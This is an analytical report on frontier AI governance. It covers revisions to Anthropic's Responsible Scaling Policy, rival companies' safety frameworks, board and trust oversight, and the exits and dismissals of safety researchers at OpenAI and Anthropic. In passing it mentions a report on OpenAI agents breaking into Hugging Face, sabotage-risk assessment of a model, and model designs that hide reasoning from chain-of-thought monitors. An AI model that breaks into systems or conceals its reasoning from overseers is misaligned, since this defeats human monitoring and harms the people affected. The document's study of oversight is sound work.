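### What Anthropic promised from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suits this method best because it is the oldest framework of its kind and has a detailed changelog. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group.

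The first version, from September 2023, was based on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to, say, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, and Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined until it knew more.

Anthropic's central promise, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

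In October 2024 Anthropic kept the promise but widened the exception. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also loosened rules it had found hard to keep. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists lapses from the policy's first year: one round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set was not designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed work and the science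 could not support a precise margin. The lapses were small and the explanations are plausible, but in both cases the company changed the rule to fit what it could do.

In 2024, Anthropic replaced tests it had specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the best tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. The board therefore lost a chance to decide, before anyone had seen the results, what would count as a warning.

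The 2025 revisions were narrower. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one, though it also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. The argument is reasonable, but the revision made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put it into force.

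Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the core promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

### What replaced the pause commitment

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. It separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved its most demanding promises into the recommendations.

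| Subject | Before February 2026 | From version 3.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall short, unless a rival is already creating the danger | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals | If one developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A standard for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry | Very hard for one company to reach alone |
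| AI that does AI research | Extra duties once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Extra duties once AI doubles the pace of progress | Fixed thresholds proved ambiguous |
| Safeguards for future models | Escalating safety levels | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained | Lists of controls are too rigid |

Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the catastrophic risk is contained, while Anthropic's own protections are worse.

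"Highly capable" is a very high bar. A model reaches it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

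Anthropic has revised this definition twice. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI tools that merely offset a slowdown from other causes would not count, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The timing of the rewrite looks suspicious at first. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher two weeks after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. Anthropic had admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

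However, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that staff were discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it did not think the old rule required one. Opus 4.6 may have made the rewrite more urgent, but it can't have been the original cause.

### Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps

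Anthropic has replaced its promise to stop with a commitment to explain its decisions. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The report describes how the models could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it proceeds partly because rivals are creating similar dangers, it must describe how it compares with them and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

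The old framework had no regular account of this kind. Reports on internal models are especially useful to an overseer because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

A Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress and try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. One goal was to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, using an automated system whose results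 it compared with the outsiders'.

The example shows that a public goal can produce real work. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the comparison itself. Williams and Freund have the same concern about the new arrangements in general, which still rely largely on self-reporting.

### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic has an explicit rule sending decisions about dangerous models to its board, but it covers a narrow case. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, did not think he had seen such a rule.

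Normally, staff draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the criticism and the decision afterwards.

Both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis," the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The trustees have no vote on an ordinary release, but this rule lets them block a Risk Report that depends on the argument management has the strongest commercial reason to make.

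But management decides whether the argument has played a major role. Anthropic had a reason to deny that a model had crossed the old thresholds, and under the new rule it has a similar but weaker reason to find that the absolute risk is low, because that finding avoids the need for approval. Risk Reports also follow their own schedule and do not accompany each release, so customers may already be using a model when the overseers vote on the report that covers it. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports.

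Outside reviewers, who must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, could help directors and trustees who are not AI specialists. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026, however, the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. The Trust also has a right to regular briefings. This fills part of the gap in expertise that opened when Paul Christiano left the Trust.

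The reviewers' comments may still come too late. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

In July 2026 Anthropic also reduced the number of employees entitled to read the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. As a result, fewer people could notice if the public version omitted something important.

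Oversight is weakest when the policy itself changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, which has no veto. Mowshowitz writes that he has confirmation that the board approved version 3.0 only "very recently", after staff had discussed the idea for about a year. The public doesn't know when the directors first saw a draft or whether any of them objected. Either way, no director could have held management to the pause commitment once the majority had voted to remove it.

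### Rivals in the other companies' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar allowances for competition. Under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 it added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

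OpenAI's November 2026 account of its overseers is also vaguer about the Safety and Security Committee's approval than its 2025 agreement with the attorney general. This apparent weakening may only reflect the difference between the two kinds of document, and the agreement is the one with legal force.

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By February 2025 it was describing some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warning that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made much the same change a year later. DeepMind has also made additions to its framework, including a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

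Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies added or widened allowances in their frameworks for what their rivals did. Their owners, boards and legal structures are very different, which suggests that shared pressure caused the changes, rather than one weak board. Imitation may explain some of them, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

### The dispute over version 3.0

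Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, telling TIME magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models and that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn and said it would do as well as its competitors or better if they were all transparently doing the right thing.

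Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, puts more weight on the faults of the old policy. He thinks companies know too little about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely. The old thresholds also distorted the company's judgement, because admitting that a model had crossed one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. He thinks the highest standard of security is out of reach for now and regulation strong enough to bind everyone is unlikely. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, and says he has written down for himself when one would be a good idea.

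Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise to pause and followed through, which would have left it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions, which they prefer. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

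They still object that a gloomy Risk Report will not cause the public outcry that releasing a dangerous model in breach of the old promise would have caused. They add that other companies may copy the retreat without copying the reports. They also think Anthropic could easily have promised more, for example that its board would have to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

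Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises on which people had relied, and of benefiting from the belief that those promises were binding. He quotes a comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. When one critic wrote that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Mowshowitz does credit Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly making it just before a release, and he doesn't argue that the company should pause merely because it once said it would.

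The defence is that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the document, which Habryka accepts. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and never claimed they would stay fixed. Thomas, however, says that many employees, himself included, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

The right to revise is a weaker defence than it seems. A promise that a company can withdraw still has some force if withdrawing it is embarrassing, and Anthropic relied on that. In its post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would be a "forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as requirements, and reports that this worked for ASL-3. If the commitments were firm enough to change what employees did, outsiders were entitled to rely on them too.

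### Incentives, ignorance or a race that nobody can leave

The people who revised these policies knew as much about frontier AI as anyone. When they cite competition as the reason for loosening a rule, it suggests that they lacked the will to keep it. Anthropic also says that it could not tell when a model had crossed a line, and that its pause would not have made the world safer. Each of these three explanations fits some of the changes better than others.

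Companies have retreated from fixed thresholds because their understanding of the risks is limited. Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

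The whole field shares this ignorance, so more expert directors would have shared it too. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the pause commitment. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, as Anthropic says it did with ASL-3. That was practical because the ASL-3 safeguards weren't too burdensome. At the next level, where the uncertainty was similar, the same caution could have stopped the company altogether, because the required safeguards might have been impossible to achieve without help from governments.

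The pattern of the revisions also suggests that Anthropic changed rules partly because they were burdensome. The rules it loosened or removed mostly limited what it could build or release, while the new ones mostly require it to report, explain or consult. If the company had only been correcting mistakes, one would expect it to have tightened limits about as often as it loosened them. However, Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and nobody has counted the changes systematically.

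Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement links incentives and understanding. Whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold was partly a subjective question, and one of the answers would have been expensive. This could have influenced the judgement even if no one lied, because people tend to settle on the answer they find easier to accept when the evidence is unclear. Directors who received only the conclusion would have seen an ordinary technical judgement.

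The third explanation is a collective action problem, in which each company acts reasonably but the result is bad for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each have a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully tell its board that the other three points will remain even if it stops. A company that stops also loses customers and influence over the others. All four boards may therefore approve their models, adding four points in total, even though each might have preferred that all four stop. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators.

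If this is right, the removal of the pause commitment was not a failure of Anthropic's overseers, because even a fully informed, expert, independent and powerful board would have approved it. The industry lacked an overseer with power over all the companies at once.

The argument is weaker for a company in the lead. If no rival has a comparable model, a release creates a new danger and may also push the others to hurry. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was arguably in the lead in early 2026, and points out that the new policy lets it reach most thresholds first. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead applies only from the "highly capable" level. Kaplan's description of a company that adds no risk while others are going ahead therefore fits a follower better than it fits Anthropic.

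### Evidence that could separate them

The most direct evidence would be the papers given to the board and the Trust before they considered version 3.0, but none of these are public. If the directors examined how rivals would respond to a pause and how Anthropic's absence would affect safety research, that would support the collective action argument. If they mostly discussed revenue, recruitment and fundraising, incentives would be the better explanation. Long disagreements over what the tests meant would point to limits of understanding.

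Later behaviour can tell us something even without the papers.

- If the science of testing improves and Anthropic restores firm thresholds, ambiguity was probably a real obstacle. If the tests improve and the thresholds stay loose, it was probably a convenient one.
- If a law or an agreement comes to bind all the leading companies, a company that was held back only by the race should accept strict limits readily. One that mainly wants to grow will find a new objection.
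- A company that believes no one can stop alone should campaign hard for rules that stop everyone. In March 2026 Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts lagged behind its own logic.

Anthropic's chief executive has since done more of that campaigning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, they include mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties and measures against AI improving itself without human involvement. The proposals fit the collective action argument, although they came after a summer of incidents had made regulation more popular.

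Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's six-week delay to the training of its next model, announced eleven days after its shares began trading, is at least a step in that direction, and the company took it without a binding commitment. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* answers that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. The practical argument for having commitments is that an overseer can't plan around such inconsistent behavior.

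In its Roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If that framework names a condition under which Anthropic itself must slow down, and requires the Trust's consent to change it, the trustees will have a power to block changes that the 2023 promise never gave them.

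## Insider accounts: resignations and dismissals of safety staff

Safety staff know more about a frontier model than almost any director or trustee, because they run the tests and write the reports, but they have no vote on its release. When they resign in protest, or management dismisses them after a dispute, their exits help show whether information and understanding are enough for effective oversight. These exits also change what a board knows, because it gets much of its information from safety staff.

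### The exits from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Person or team | Role | Stated reason or complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, dismissed | OpenAI researcher | OpenAI used a pretext after he took security concerns to the board | He leaked information |
| 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, left | OpenAI researcher | Would not promise never to criticise the company | Backed down after press coverage |
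| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned; OpenAI disbanded their team | Heads of Superalignment at OpenAI | Leike: products came before safety, and computing power was short | Safety work must keep pace, and releases can wait |
| January 2026 | A senior safety executive, dismissed | OpenAI | Had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns | She discriminated against a male employee, which she denies |
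| Early 2026 | A safety researcher, resigned | Anthropic | The world is in danger | – |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, resigned | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing and gambling with people's lives | No immediate comment, though a senior colleague agreed with him |
| 1 October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, dismissed | Safety and alignment researchers at OpenAI | OpenAI punished them for their safety work | They broke rules on sensitive information |

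Eight of these ten people worked at OpenAI. Coxon was one of the first to leave Anthropic over AI safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The safety researcher who left before him went on to pursue poetry.

OpenAI attributed each of its dismissals to misconduct. A company would give that reason whether it was punishing a critic or enforcing its rules, so the explanation does little to show which happened. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The executive lost her job within weeks of raising her objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) remark in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that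 almost nobody could prove this was retaliation.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years.

OpenAI's promise to the team was smaller than it sounds because it covered 20% of a fixed stock of computing power, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, that share would fall from 20% to 4%. OpenAI could also hold back most of the promised computing power until the later years without technically breaking its word.

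Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. In his view, OpenAI was not on course to have security, monitoring and alignment ready for the next generations of models, and "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman agreed in a joint reply that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and said it was fine if their safety standard delayed releases. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company.

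Leike's complaint shows that management controlled how OpenAI's computing power was allocated. He was one of the field's leading researchers, and he said his team needed more but could not get it. How much of this the board heard at the time is unknown. The complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the four years had hardly begun.

Other employees described similar pressure, telling the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May 2024, the month Leike left. OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been "stressful for our teams", according to Press Herald (2024). Whistleblower Network News reports that five senators then asked Altman how the company checked its progress on its safety commitments.

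Two weeks after Sutskever's resignation, OpenAI announced the SSC, which Altman initially helped lead. The other members were three directors and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Observer's *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024) notes that all five employees had backed Altman in November 2023, either by resigning or by signing the staff letter. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, told the Observer that she did not expect the other members to have anything like an equal voice.

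Until OpenAI made the committee independent that September, a complaint about management's priorities would have gone to a body that the chief executive helped lead. The committee's first membership also shows that OpenAI's safety experts were divided, since the five who joined it knew the technology about as well as Leike did and were willing to stay.

### Exit agreements

Many departing employees could not have spoken as freely as Leike. Kokotajlo, who left the same year, had to choose between signing a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI and risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down once journalists reported the story, but Sayidali and colleagues say the law would have given him little protection.

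In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. AP reports that they wanted the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained a copy of their letter, wrote to Altman that such agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024).

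These terms distort the record, because a former employee who stayed silent before the summer of 2024 may have been content with OpenAI's safety work or may have been unable to afford losing their shares. The agreements were most likely to silence people whose shares made up most of their savings, so the critics who spoke were probably richer, more stubborn or more alarmed than the typical departing employee.

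### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and was not a member of the safety staff. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety.

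Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes a thread in which the researcher wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. Days earlier, the nonprofit METR had published its report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he called the report something of a shock.

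According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which reproduces the thread in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but were racing to build the technology first. They believed they had to build it themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, but concluded that no company could develop such systems responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

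If he is right, two companies with different levels of understanding behaved in much the same way, and the race was the factor they shared. This fits the collective action argument about the safety frameworks. But it is one man's impression, and he spent only part of a year at Anthropic. He helped build models and did not sit in on release decisions, so he may not have known what the directors asked for or refused.

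*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to find one. Coxon quit and Hubinger stayed, although both had inside knowledge and agreed on the danger.

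Coxon accepted that his departure alone would not slow anyone down. Four days later Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman agreed. Amodei had already signed a statement in July about the need to buy time, so Coxon is very unlikely to have changed Amodei's mind, though the timing suggests that public pressure helped.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had central roles in OpenAI's safety work. Korbak had helped write the company's safety strategy. Wang co-led its programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni tested models for misalignment. Korbak and Balesni had also led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, with co-authors from several rival companies. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and people can read those steps for signs of bad intentions.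 Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors wanted companies to preserve people's ability to do this.

In the summer of 2026 the two men feared that OpenAI and its competitors would adopt new designs that might let models reason more internally and write less of their reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it before he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

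Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. Both were safety specialists with defensible aims. These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction published in Hindustan Times.

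On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

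They say that OpenAI gave its reasons only orally.

- Korbak heard that the cause was how he had communicated with METR, without being told what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
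- Wang heard that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening one sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman for OpenAI later said that the access itself was not the problem.

### Their letter and OpenAI's answer

A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's SSC, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of The Information's story, which they said hurt their campaign for limits across the industry. They wrote that OpenAI was still making up its rules on working with METR during the investigation, and that they had followed the norms at the time. They did not ask for their jobs back, but asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit embedded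 assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the company had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They also agreed that the industry had to keep models monitorable. Financial Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

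Neither side has documented its case. OpenAI has not said what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it, or which written rule they broke. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. The researchers have not published their messages to Greenblatt, and some of those messages no longer exist. They reject a rumour about a shared board-level memo as a mistaken assumption but do not explain what the memo was. They claim that OpenAI punished them for their views, but they infer this from the timing and the lack of a better explanation. Balesni said part of him hoped it had just been a badly run investigation, with paranoia and too little sleep after a hard summer.

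The other employees whom the security team questioned could provide a better test of OpenAI's explanation. If people who had never criticised the company also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the explanation would look weak. It would look much stronger if OpenAI also fired them, or found that the three researchers had passed on design secrets. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi allows that the stated reason may have been a pretext, or that the offence may have been so serious that the company had no choice, though he reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers.

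The SSC is one of the few bodies that could settle the dispute, since it can demand the investigation file in confidence. The published answer to the letter came from research leaders, who are part of the management the committee oversees. Press accounts mention no reply from the committee, although it may have answered privately or made its own inquiries.

The committee has lost a source of information, whatever the three did. Balesni was in touch with a board member about a technical danger, and Korbak had argued for giving investigators more access. Directors who want the same information now depend more on Glaese and the other managers, who may be honest but whose own decisions are in dispute. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13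 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### From 13 signatures to 1,386

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. They demanded to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

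"Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, had far more support. Wang counted 1,386 signatories including herself, and 394 of them worked at OpenAI. She guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier companies. The signatories warned that industry, government and society might need the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, and that competitive pressure made it hard for a company to slow down alone.

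The hundredfold increase in signatures is a poor measure of how much worry grew, because the second letter was safer to sign. The first accused employers of silencing their staff, so signing it was risky. The second had the support of Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and employees take little risk in signing a statement their boss has already signed. Wang estimates that about nine in ten employees did not sign, whether because they disagreed, were afraid, or never gave it much thought.

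The names at the top of the second letter are more informative than the number of signatures. These people run research at leading companies and have considerable power over what those companies train, yet they wanted the ability to slow down to come from outside. Some critics will see this as an excuse, but it is hard to argue that leaders who sign such a statement have failed to slow down because nobody explained the danger to them.

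### What an exit can and cannot prove

The cases of Leike, Coxon and the three dismissed researchers show that people inside these companies, close to the decision-makers, knew about the risks, but their knowledge did not lead to the outcome they wanted. In the formula for successful oversight, information and understanding can both be close to 1 for a safety researcher, while the chance of prevailing is close to zero because the researcher has no authority over the release.

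For the same reason, departures are weaker evidence about boards. They do not show what directors would have done if they had known what the staff knew and had a legal right to act on it. Better-informed directors might have given Leike the computing power he wanted.

Departures also do not show that the people who left were right. Coxon fears that AI could already be slipping out of control by the end of 2027, which nobody can check yet. The Hugging Face break-in fits Leike's worries about security and monitoring, but a Superalignment team with all its promised computing power might not have prevented it. Managers also know things that a researcher may not, such as the company's finances or a rival's upcoming releases.

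Insider accounts are skewed towards conflict, just as boardroom crises are easier to see than quiet successes. People who leave in anger are more likely to post publicly about it than people who leave for better pay or to have a child. Speaking out is also less risky for critics with good job offers elsewhere, and safety researchers currently have many.

We also lack a base rate. Ten publicised exits in two and a half years are very few among 14,000 or more employees, but they should be compared with the number of safety staff, and with how often similar engineers leave companies where no one fears a catastrophe. The companies do not publish the figures this would require, so nobody can say whether OpenAI loses safety staff unusually fast or whether their exits just get more publicity. Anthropic's shorter list may mean that its staff have less to complain about. It may also mean that people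 who joined for its mission find it harder to leave, or that they had more to lose before its shares began trading.

Former employees and the company both have interests that could bias their accounts. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety. This gave him a reason to criticise his old employer, though he may also have moved because he cared about safety. Dismissed employees have an interest in saying they were fired for their principles, while the company has an interest in saying they mishandled secrets.

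Accounts from the people who stayed are the most neglected evidence, and they differ. Hubinger thinks the danger is grave and works on it from inside. Pachocki called The Information's report on Astra "confused", but said he too wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Glaese and Korbak disagreed about how much an investigator should see. According to thezvi, nobody then at OpenAI commented on the dismissals, which could mean they trusted the decision or feared being dismissed too.

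### How fear keeps information from a board

A director usually learns of a hidden problem because someone decides to report it, so a small change in people's willingness to report can have a large effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten employees know of a flaw and each independently has a 20% chance of telling the board. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the board's chance of hearing falls to 40%. If only three specialists know of the flaw, the same cut lowers the board's chance from 49% to 14%. Fear of dismissal is therefore most likely to keep a problem from the board when few people understand it.

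The real effect could be worse, because colleagues' decisions are not independent and the same dismissal frightens everyone on a team. Unclear rules add to this, since cautious employees who do not know what is allowed will avoid even some things that are. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff will not tell auditors what is really happening, which would also make the embedded assessors less effective. Both are in a dispute with OpenAI, and no survey of its staff has tested their claims.

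Companies have some secrets worth protecting, because a leaked model design could help a competitor or a state build a dangerous system with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has put its exceptions in writing. Its staff should share information with METR, apart from model architectures and a few other categories, so they don't have to guess what they can share.

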